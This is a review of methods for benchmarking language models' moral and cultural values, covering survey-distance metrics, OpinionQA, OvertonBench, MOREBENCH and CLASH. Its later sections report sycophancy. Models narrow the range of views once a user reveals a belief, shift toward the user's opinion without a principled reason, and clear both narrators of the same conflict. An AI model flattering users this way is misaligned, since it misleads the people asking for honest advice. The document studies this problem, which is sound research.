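The values that models and people declared in a questionnaire were only weakly related to the values they showed in the scenarios, with correlations of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation compares profiles of just ten numbers, so 0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, and the data can't show whether people and models differ. Stated values may still help predict decisions, but a developer can't use a questionnaire as a substitute for testing those decisions.

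Huang and colleagues also asked four models to pick the action that best expressed a named value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models had to answer as a person who held that value. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. This matters for steerable pluralism because these models are slightly better at recognising a perspective than at acting on it.

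### A protocol for stable measurements

Khan and colleagues recommend registering the test plan in advance, so that researchers can't choose the format that gives the most striking result. Röttger and colleagues advise using formats that resemble the intended use and limiting conclusions to those settings.

1. Write at least ten versions of each prompt, with different tones, points of view and amounts of background. For ratings, reverse the meaning of half the statements. Have people check that every version describes the same conflict, and publish the results for each version as well as the average.
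2. Ask each version several times in fresh conversations, at the temperature that users normally get. Report how often the same prompt produces a different verdict, because an effect of wording has to be larger than that to count.
3. Present the options in both orders and report the two results separately. A model that always picks the first option will favour each side half the time once the orders are averaged. On a contested scenario, this would look like a perfect match with a divided public.
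4. Count refusals, neutral answers and replies that argue both sides as separate outcomes. If 100 runs produce 30 verdicts for leaving, 10 for staying and 60 refusals, report 30, 10 and 60%. Dropping the refusals would turn this into 75% support for leaving.
5. Put an interval around every score, and calculate it by resampling whole scenarios and prompt versions instead of individual replies. Suppose ten versions of one scenario get ten replies each, and five versions always produce "leave" while the other five always produce "stay". Treating the 100 replies as independent gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points. But there are really only ten independent results, and the margin is about 31 points.

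## Scoring a model against the spread of human answers

Researchers score a model by comparing how often it picks each option with how often people in a country pick it. If 40% of the country picks the lowest of four options and the model picks it 25% of the time, the score has to combine that gap with the gaps on the other three options. Several formulas do this, and the choice of formula can change which of two models scores as closer to the country.

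### Four distances

Let p_k be the share of people who choose option k, q_k the model's share, and K the number of options. The simplest measure, the difference of means, treats the options as numbers and compares the averages:

|Σ k · p_k − Σ k · q_k|.

The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps costs twice as much as moving them by one. If F(k) is the share of answers at option k or lower, then

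W = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(K−1) − F_Q(K−1)|.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model's percentages predict the human answers:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p_k log₂(p_k / q_k).

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects that swapping the human and model distributions changes the divergence, so the verdict on a model can depend on which distribution comes first. The divergence is also infinite if the model never picks an option that some people picked.

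The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, used earlier to measure disagreement between countries, here compares a country with a model, giving each equal weight. It ranges from 0 to 1 when measured in bits. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

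The difference of means and the Wasserstein distance take the order of a rating scale into account. The two divergences do not, so they can penalise an answer one step away from people's as much as one at the far end of the scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance for the World Values Survey's ten-point questions. But "acceptable", "unacceptable" and "not a moral issue" have no natural order, and using the Wasserstein distance would require imposing one. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) switches to the Jensen–Shannon distance for such questions.

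### Two models and a divided country

Suppose a country's answers split 40/10/10/40% on a four-point scale from "never acceptable" to "always acceptable". Model 1 divides its answers evenly between the two middle options, and model 2 always picks "never acceptable". The last column shows the score for answering at random.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0/50/50/0% | 100/0/0/0% | 25/25/25/25% |
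| Difference of means | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) | Infinite | Infinite | 0.28 bits |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.61 bits | 0.40 bits | 0.07 bits |

The Wasserstein distance here is the sum of the gaps between the country's running totals and the model's. The country's totals are 40, 50 and 60%. Model 1's are 0, 50 and 100%, so its distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. Model 2's are all 100%, so its distance is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5.

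Model 1 has the country's exact mean and the smaller Wasserstein distance, but model 2 is closer by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Model 1 never gives either of the two answers that together account for 80% of people's choices, while model 2 gives one of them but never the other. A designer who cares about how far the model's answers are from people's will prefer model 1, and model 2 will suit one who cares more about whether the model ever gives the answers people give. Random answers beat both models on every measure except the mean, where they tie with model 1. As with MultiTP, a good score on such a divided question is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the country.

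Researchers often make the Kullback–Leibler divergence finite by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. If model 1 gives each extreme option 1%, its divergence is 3.8 bits, but if it gives each 0.1%, the divergence is 6.5 bits.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances separately and also averages them with equal weight. The same average here, with the Wasserstein distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.52 for model 1 and 0.56 for model 2, so model 1 narrowly wins. Model 2 would win if the Wasserstein distance had a weight below about 39%. Because the result depends on the weighting, the separate figures are more useful than the average.

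### OpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the score that many later studies adapted. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans, with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. For each question with N options, not counting refusals, the score is

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1).

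Dividing the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value, N − 1, keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a ten-point question counts no more than a four-point one. A hedging last option such as "about the same" gets the average value of the other options so that it doesn't count as an extreme answer.

The researchers read the token probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% probability to one option.

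Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of particular groups. They tried three ways of giving this instruction and, for each question, kept whichever answer matched the group best. This favours the models, since the best of three attempts will sometimes match by luck, but the instruction still brought their answers only modestly closer to the groups' answers.

They call OpinionQA a probe and warn against optimising models for it indiscriminately, because an exact match with public opinion may not be desirable.

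### GlobalOpinionQA

The method became international with Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, compiled 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model gave each option and the share of respondents in each country who chose it. They then averaged over the questions:

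similarity = average of (1 − Jensen–Shannon distance).

In the invented example, this score would be about 0.22 for model 1 and about 0.37 for model 2, while OpinionQA's score would be 0.73 for model 1 and 0.50 for model 2. The two best-known scores in this field would therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

Durmus and colleagues tested one model, which Anthropic had trained mostly on English text and with feedback mainly from North Americans. They forced it to choose an option by starting its reply with words to the effect that, if it had to select one, its answer would be the letter that came next.

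In the first experiment, the model answered the questions as written. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they were far more concentrated on a single option. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

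In the second test, the prompt asked the model how someone from a named country would respond, for six countries. Its answers became most similar to those of the country named, but some overshot. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it answered for a Russian, so it went from 30 percentage points too low to 43 too high. It gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", the answer of 42% of Russians. The model justified its verdict with generalisations about Orthodox Christianity and traditional families.

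The third experiment asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated them, and native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Changing the language did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak it. In Russian, for instance, its answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. One question was whether a government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. The model defended free speech when asked in Turkish, but when asked in English how a Turk would answer, it predicted support for the restriction, which 57% of Turkish respondents favoured in the survey.

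Shuffling the options left the main conclusions largely unchanged, but the country comparisons are still hard to interpret. Most of the questions are about politics and policy or particular countries and regions, so a high overall similarity may have little to do with moral views. The score also treats answers as unordered categories, although many of the questions use scales such as "very important" to "not important at all".

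As with the Reddit dilemmas, a model that always gives the majority answer will also score as more similar to groups whose members mostly agree. On a yes-or-no question, its similarity score is 0.77 for a country that splits 90/10 and 0.51 for one that splits 60/40. Part of any difference between two countries' scores may therefore reflect how much people within each country agree.

### How the answers are drawn

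A model's answer distribution depends on how the researcher generates its answers. Libovický (2026) measured this effect in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, using 143 World Values Survey questions and four small open models. The study compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so produces a single fixed answer, with repeated sampling, which produces a spread. Under each method, the models either gave only a number or wrote out their reasoning first.

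The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' average answers in English and Americans' average answers, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A lower value means the two sets of answers are closer.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
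| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Three different models come first, depending on the column. For comparison, Libovický computes the same measure between countries and gets 0.009 for the United States and Britain, and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. On a ten-point scale, these correspond to typical gaps of about 0.9 and 2.4 points. Mistral's reasoned answers are 1.3 points from the American averages when sampled, similar to the gap between two Western countries. With greedy decoding, they are 3.9 points away, much further than Germans are from Iranians.

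Sampling brought the averages closer in all eight comparisons and lowered the Kullback–Leibler divergence in seven. Reasoning had mixed effects. Among the sampled answers, it helped three models but doubled EuroLLM's error. Libovický recommends reasoning prompts with sampling, partly because the combination resembles ordinary use and partly because it best matched the surveys. Resemblance to ordinary use is a sound reason if the benchmark is about what users will read. Choosing the method for its match with the surveys is circular, because researchers can't find out how human models are with a method they picked for making models look most human.

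The estimates need many samples. The squared difference stabilized after about 100 samples and the divergence after several hundred. Most of the earlier studies Libovický lists used between one and ten.

A change that adds almost no knowledge of public opinion can still improve a model's score. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) started with a small Llama model whose average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.22. Training it on human answer distributions reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Choosing a single better temperature for all questions, without any training, reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Temperature can make a model less certain, but it never changes which option the model gives the highest probability. Adjusting the model's confidence alone therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that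 training did.

### Whether the answers belong together

All these distances treat each question separately. Suppose half the people in a country accept divorce, and the same half accept abortion. A model that accepts each independently in half of its runs matches both splits. But in a quarter of its runs it accepts divorce and rejects abortion, a combination that nobody in the country holds.

Libovický's self-correlation distance is designed to detect this. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and each conversation counted as one respondent. The steps are:

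1. Across the people in a country, calculate the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions. This gives a table C_human.
2. Do the same across the model's conversations to get C_model.
3. Subtract one table from the other, square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root.

This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between models and the United States in the English-language results. Mistral's sampled, reasoned answers had the closest averages of all but still scored 1.62. They were close to the average American answer to each question, but they were related to one another in ways that Americans' answers are not.

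Libovický concludes that the models are too rigid because their answers correlate with one another more strongly than people's do. This is true of Mistral and EuroLLM, but LLaMA 3's number-only answers had weaker correlations than those of any of the six countries. Across all the tests, setups that better matched people's average answers tended to be worse at matching the correlations between them, but this reported trade-off was weakly reversed within EuroLLM and Qwen.

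Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They compared two ways of making a small model answer as ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives: a short instruction, and extra training on Reddit posts from each group. The trained versions came closer to most groups' answers on individual questions. The researchers then checked whether questions whose average answers rise and fall together across the real groups also do so across the simulated groups. The instructed model scored 0.16 and the trained versions 0.09, on a scale where random shuffling scores about 0 and two halves of the human sample, compared with each other, score 0.999.

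Both studies used small models, so the strongest current models may not fail to the same degree. The studies still show that a benchmark for simulated respondents needs a test across questions. Such a test matters less for a model that advises one user on one dilemma.

### A ceiling from sampling error

Even a perfect model would not score a distance of zero, because the survey is only a sample of the country and the model's runs are only a sample of its answers. With n respondents and m runs, the expected Wasserstein distance for a perfect model is roughly

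0.8 × Σ √(F(k)(1 − F(k))) × √(1/n + 1/m).

For the country that splits 40/10/10/40%, the sum is about 1.48. With 1,200 respondents and 100 runs, a perfect model would score about 0.12, almost entirely because of the small number of runs. If the researcher reads the model's probabilities directly, the 1/m term disappears and the score falls to 0.03. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* warns that a group with only 15 survey respondents gives a less stable target than one with 350. Here, a perfect model would score about 0.30 with 15 respondents, which is also the distance between random answers and the country's true split.

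When the sampling is too complicated for a formula, researchers can randomly split the human respondents in half and measure the distance between the halves. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, did this for American groups defined by characteristics such as party and religion. They measured distance as the share of people who would have to change their answers to make two distributions equal. For groups defined by one, two and three characteristics, the halves differed by 0.079, 0.120 and 0.147, and GPT-4o-mini differed from the full groups by 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269.

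The distance between the two halves is too lenient as a target. Each half has only half the respondents, and both contain sampling error, so they differ from each other by about twice as much as a perfect model would differ from the full sample. A perfect model would score roughly 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07. Ignoring sampling error can also create false findings. GPT-4o-mini's error for Republican atheists, a rare combination, looked unusually high at 0.277, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of it to the small human sample. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups.

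The usual correction for correlations starts with r, the correlation between the two halves of the human sample. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full sample's reliability as 2r / (1 + r), and the square root of that is the ceiling, the correlation expected from a perfect prediction. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the halves correlated at only 0.35 on the ideology measure, which gives a reliability of 0.52 and a ceiling of 0.72. One of the study's models correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, higher than the other half of the humans did. A model can do this without superhuman insight because its prediction contains no human sampling error.

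Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, show that sampling error doesn't always explain a poor score. They asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 scenarios, which place each of 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations. The models' estimates correlated with the survey averages across societies at 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models raised the correlations only to 0.26 to 0.40.

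A benchmark can combine the ceiling with a baseline:

skill = (baseline distance − model's distance) / (baseline distance − perfect model's distance).

With random answers as the baseline, a score of 0 means the model is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is as good as the data can show. In the invented example, models 1 and 2 would both score below 0.

### Whose answers count

The remaining choice is the reference population. Suppose 20% of people approve of an action in a country of 1.4 billion, 80% in a country of 100 million, and 90% in a country of 10 million. Model A approves 25% of the time and model B 65%.

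| Reference population | Human approval | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average, every person equal | 24% | 1 point | 41 points |
| Every country equal | 63% | 38 points | 2 points |
| User in the large country | 20% | 5 points | 45 points |
| User in the middle country | 80% | 55 points | 15 points |
| User in the small country | 90% | 65 points | 25 points |

Model A scores better if every person counts equally, and model B scores better if every country does. Model B's error is only 2 points because the countries' answers are pooled before being compared with the model's. Compared with each country separately, it is off by at least 15 points, and by an average of 28 across the three. No single set of answers could do well on that average, because even the best one, 80% approval, would be off by 23 points. A model that adapts to the user's country could in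 principle reduce the error to zero.

Libovický's results include such a reversal. With sampled, number-only answers in English, Mistral was closer than EuroLLM to the American averages (0.041 against 0.059), but EuroLLM was closer to the Iranian ones (0.045 against 0.072). Counting the six countries equally puts Mistral ahead (0.052 against 0.063). Weighting them by population narrows its lead (about 0.053 against 0.057), because China then dominates the average and the models are nearly tied there.

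The ranking of models can also depend on which group within a country they are compared with, and a single score for the user's country would not show this. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-001 was closer than text-davinci-003 to conservatives' answers (0.707 against 0.683), while text-davinci-003 was slightly closer to liberals' answers (0.721 against 0.715).

A model's default answers may not match those of any real population. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. When the models' answers were compared with actual survey results, however, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies. A researcher who used a model's estimates for the United States as the reference would conclude that it answers like an American,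 even though the survey answers from several other societies are closer.

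## Scoring answers that set out more than one view

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice reads one reply, so comparing a thousand sampled verdicts with a national survey is a poor way to judge what that person gets. If Leila, the nurse with a job offer abroad and a father who needs care, asks what to do, the reply may recommend one course, set out several, or do both. Researchers grade such replies by how many of the public's views they include or by the quality of their reasoning.

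### Asking people whether a reply represents them

Overton pluralism is the aim that a single answer sets out all the reasonable views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the main test of it, OvertonBench. In this benchmark, the people who hold a view decide whether a reply represents it.

1. The researchers chose 60 questions. Fifteen concern American political disputes such as free speech and climate policy, and 45 concern subjects such as work, religion and family.
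2. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each person answered three of the questions in their own words, which gives about 60 people per question.
3. Each participant read eight models' replies to the same question and rated from 1 to 5 how far each reply represented their own perspective.
4. Each participant also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten answers by other people. An algorithm grouped participants who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
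5. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4.

If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, then

coverage = (number of viewpoints the reply covers) / |W(x)|,

and a model's score is its average coverage over the 60 questions. A second score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. A reply that represented only the people who want stricter laws (61%) and those with one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6 = 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

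The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical reply left out about three viewpoints in five. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Google's Gemma 3 lowest, though only Gemma differed significantly from the average. The chance that at least one of the eight models covered a given viewpoint was only 69%. Weighted scores were higher, at 0.48 on average, but seven of the eight models fell below 0.52, the score a reply would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question.

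The ranking depends heavily on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions and had the lowest weighted score on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on politics and the highest on the rest. Covering many views also differs from seeming neutral. Among the seven models that an earlier study had rated for political slant, those with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (correlation 0.41). This could easily be chance with so few models, but a bland centrist reply could plausibly seem neutral while representing few people.

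### Viewpoints with a single holder

OvertonBench's groups can be much smaller than the "significant swaths of the population" in Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, for an unweighted score of 0.50. But its weighted score was 0.068, and 6.8% of about 59 participants is four people, so each of the four viewpoints had exactly one holder. Llama 4 Maverick got the same unweighted score on that question, but the four groups it covered contained 86% of the participants.

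The rule for coverage makes this worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered when a majority of its holders feel represented, but they calculate coverage from the average rating. If 60% of a group rate a reply 5 and 40% rate it 2, the average is 3.8 and the reply fails, although most of the group feel fully represented. In a group of one, the reply passes if that person rates it 4 or higher. The researchers suggest that noisier ratings in large groups may explain why models so often miss the majority view. They tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4 and found that the top three models stayed the same, but a lower threshold doesn't solve the problem of groups of one. The weighted score is the safer of the two, and a designer could also set a minimum group size.

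A panel of 60 people can also miss views. If 2% of Americans hold some opinion, there is about a 30% chance that nobody in a random panel of 60 holds it. An opinion common in Indonesia but rare in the United States may never appear, and a model would then lose no points for leaving it out. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that designers must record who validated each view as reasonable, because that determines whose window the benchmark measures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their scores describe one setting and recommend sampling other countries and languages. For a benchmark of cross-cultural disagreement, repeating the procedure in each country would be better than adding a few foreign participants to an American panel, since a handful of Nigerians would form tiny groups in the unweighted score and barely affect the weighted one.

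### Replacing the panel with an LLM judge

Repeating the human study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave it each participant's written opinion and their ratings of other models' replies. On the 15 political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of each person's other ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini did little better than a method that only reflects how highly each person tends to rate replies.

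The headline result looks much better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores. To get this figure, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with Gemini's predictions, ranked all eight models again, and averaged the eight correlations. Seven of the eight models kept their human scores in each comparison, so putting the replaced model in a random place would still give an average of about 0.84.

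Their published scores allow a harder test, which compares all eight predictions with all eight human results.

| Model | Score from human ratings | Score from Gemini's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
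| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.26. Claude moves from seventh place in the human scores to first in Gemini's, because Gemini consistently overrated how well people would feel represented by Claude's replies. The human scores are noisy because they cover only 15 questions, which limits how closely any judge could match them. Still, a developer who used the automated version to choose between these models would often choose the wrong one.

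A judge can also carry over preferences from its training. OpenAI used a model to rank answers against its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings broadly matched those of a crowd, but OpenAI warned that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If developers train both the judge and the tested model to favour personal autonomy, the judge may not detect that a reply to Leila leaves out what she owes her father. A panel of people who believe in that duty would be more likely to notice the omission.

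### Counting claims, and what happens when the user takes a side

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) counts arguments instead of groups of people. Its method, PluralEval, breaks what a crowd wrote about a question into claims that don't overlap, then checks how many appear in a model's reply. A discussion of the arranged marriage might produce the claims that marriage needs consent, that parents know their son well, that a refusal would shame the family, and that affection can grow after a wedding. A reply that included the first and third would cover half of the claims.

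This method can use existing discussions, so it needs no new panel. But a reply can contain a claim without treating it fairly. "Some people still think parents know best" mentions the parents' argument, but few of those parents would feel represented by it. Splitting a discussion into claims is also hard to automate. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which combines structured online debates with Reddit discussions, found that leading models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. For example, a careless judge might read "Parents do know their son well, but he has to live with her" as agreeing with the parents.

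Mundada and colleagues also found that models' coverage systematically falls once the user reveals a belief. A son who asks neutrally whether to accept the marriage gets more of the arguments than one who adds that arranged marriages are outdated. People who ask for advice often reveal what they think, so a benchmark of neutrally worded questions will probably overstate the range of views users see.

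Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) explain in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that scores averaged over many users can hide whether each user heard more than one view. If a model tells a son he is right to refuse his father and tells the father that the son should obey, it has expressed both views, but neither man has heard the other's. They want a model to say that its view is one of several, point out conflicts of values, and change its position only when given a reason. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both moved towards the user's opinion and scored poorly on whether they had a principled reason for doing so. These scores depend on what the rubric counts as principled, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of whose standards it uses.

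A simpler check is to tell a model the same story from both sides. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with story pairs made from Reddit conflicts and counts how often a model clears both narrators of blame. It also counts how often the model blames both, so a model can't improve its result just by becoming harsher. The paper's training method produced the lowest rate of siding with both narrators among the methods compared. Clearing both people can be defensible on a contested scenario, so the check is most useful when a model has also told each narrator that the other is at fault.

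### Grading the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades how a model reasons through a dilemma without requiring a particular verdict, because a reply can mention every view and still reason badly about them. It has 1,000 scenarios, in which the model either advises a person or acts on its own. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per scenario. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another, proceeds clearly, helps the person, and avoids harmful advice.

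Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A perfect response meets every positive criterion and no negative one. A short invented rubric for Leila might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Considers that her father would prefer her care | +3 |
| Asks whether the carer will be reliable | +2 |
| Suggests a trial period before she decides | +1 |
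| Advises her to hide the offer from her father | −2 |

A response that meets the first two criteria and avoids the last gets 7 of the 8 available points, whether it tells her to go or stay. The researchers tested this neutrality on 30 cases by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both averages were far below 1, probably because few writers would include everything on such a long checklist in about 500 words.

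An LLM judge, GPT-oss-120b, applies the criteria. It scored at least 76 out of 100 against one expert's labels, on a measure that penalises both missed criteria and false credit. This is its lowest score across three models' responses and two kinds of scenario, which is more honest to report than an overall average. The strongest judge tested, GPT-5, scored only 77 and cost about 80 times as much.

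In the main results, neither a model's size nor its performance on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well it did. A smaller set of 150 scenarios tested whether models can reason within each of five moral theories. The models scored higher on two of them: Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total happiness it produces, and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, which requires acting on principles that could hold for everyone. The others were Aristotle's ethics of character and two theories, from T. M. Scanlon and David Gauthier, that base morality on agreement between people. *MOREBENCH* suggests that common training methods may have caused the difference. With only 30 scenarios per theory, part of it could also come from some rubrics being easier to satisfy.

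All five theories belong to the Western tradition, and none makes filial piety central in the way Confucian ethics does. Of the experts who wrote the rubrics, 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada, and none came from Africa, the Middle East or China. A second expert reviewed each rubric, which helps correct personal quirks but not assumptions that both experts share. The test with opposite conclusions doesn't rule out such assumptions either, because a rubric can be fair to both verdicts and still give "respects Leila's autonomy" three points and "considers the family's standing" none. Asking philosophers in Lagos and Jakarta to write new rubrics for the same scenarios would show whether the ranking of models depends on who wrote the criteria.

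### Ambivalence and a character's perspective

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the English original of MCLASH, has a model judge an action as a described character would, without asking experts what good reasoning contains. Each high-stakes dilemma comes with 11 characters. In one dilemma, a bank teller has overpaid a customer by $900 and will lose her job unless the branch takes the money back from the customer's account. A character who puts protecting coworkers first should approve of taking the money back, and one who puts the customer's consent first should not. For a character who cares about both equally, the correct answer is "ambiguous".

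| Model | Accuracy when the character sees both sides but favours one | Accuracy when the character is equally torn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 97.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 26.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 62.9% |

On the torn characters, three of these models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Models that write out long reasoning before answering usually did better than related models on the clear cases and worse on the torn ones. Lee and colleagues found that when the reasoning failed, the model had often picked one side early.

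Most readers would seemingly answer "ambiguous" for a torn character, since three students who didn't know the intended answers labelled the descriptions almost identically. Still, the character has to do something, so a model might reasonably use a detail that tips the balance, such as the customer's wealth. When characters first favoured one value and later came to hold both equally, models were also 43 points less accurate on the current view than on the earlier one. The right answer for the current view is again "ambiguous", so much of that drop probably reflects difficulty with ambiguous cases rather than a failure to detect the character's change.

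These results are encouraging for steerable pluralism, where a model takes up a stated perspective on request, as long as the perspective has a clear priority. Models were generally easier to steer with third-person questions than with first-person ones, though first-person questions worked better for some values, such as safety. Real users are more likely to resemble the torn character, because people with a clear priority need advice less.

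### The same verdict on different grounds

A model's verdict can match a person's but rest on a different reason. Leila's father might think she should stay because children owe their parents care, while a model's answer might favour her staying because a hired carer could neglect him. If the carer proves excellent, only the father's reason still applies. Matching verdicts on one version of a scenario therefore don't guarantee matching verdicts on another.

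*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 items from ETHICS. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item. For three of the five types of item, they also chose the reasons for their labels from a fixed list, which included harm, gratitude and keeping promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did the same task, and their labels matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items.

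The researchers measured the overlap in grounds as the number of principles two parties both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and justice and the other picks harm and gratitude, the overlap is 1/3.

| Average overlap in grounds | Everyday morality | Excuses for not doing a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Between a person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |
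| Between two leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Machidon and colleagues rightly conclude that models share people's verdicts much more than their grounds. But people don't share many grounds with one another either, only slightly more than they share with models, and the person–model figures include four weaker open models. The larger contrast is that the leading models agree with one another far more than people do. Russo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the values behind verdicts on Reddit dilemmas.

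Five annotators are too few to represent any population, and ETHICS had already removed the items on which people disagreed. The grounds a model states may also differ from what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test for a contested scenario is to change one fact, such as the quality of the carer, and see whether the model's verdict changes when people's verdicts do.

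### When listing views becomes evasion

A reply that only gives Leila five views could have perfect coverage and leave her no closer to a decision. Critics made a similar complaint about the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec. In the discussion *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, one called its approach "bothsidesism", and another wanted models to focus on separating facts from values. That distinction would help Leila, because she can find out whether the carer is reliable, but whether paying a carer fulfils her duty depends on what she thinks a daughter owes.

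But a model can achieve coverage and still give advice. A good reply could explain why people disagree and then say which choice follows from which belief. If Leila thinks her father's safety and comfort are what matter, she can go, but if she thinks she owes it to him to be there herself, she should stay or look for work nearby. People on both sides could feel represented, and Leila would have advice she could act on.

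Scoring rules can encourage or discourage answers that set out more than one view. OvertonBench has no penalty for length, so a model may gain by adding a sentence for every conceivable opinion. The harder version of MOREBENCH multiplies the score by 1,000 divided by the average response length in characters, so a model that averages 3,000 characters keeps a third of its score. That discourages padding but also lowers the score of a model that explains an unfamiliar view properly. Reporting coverage, usefulness to the person asking, and length separately would avoid building one fixed trade-off into the score.

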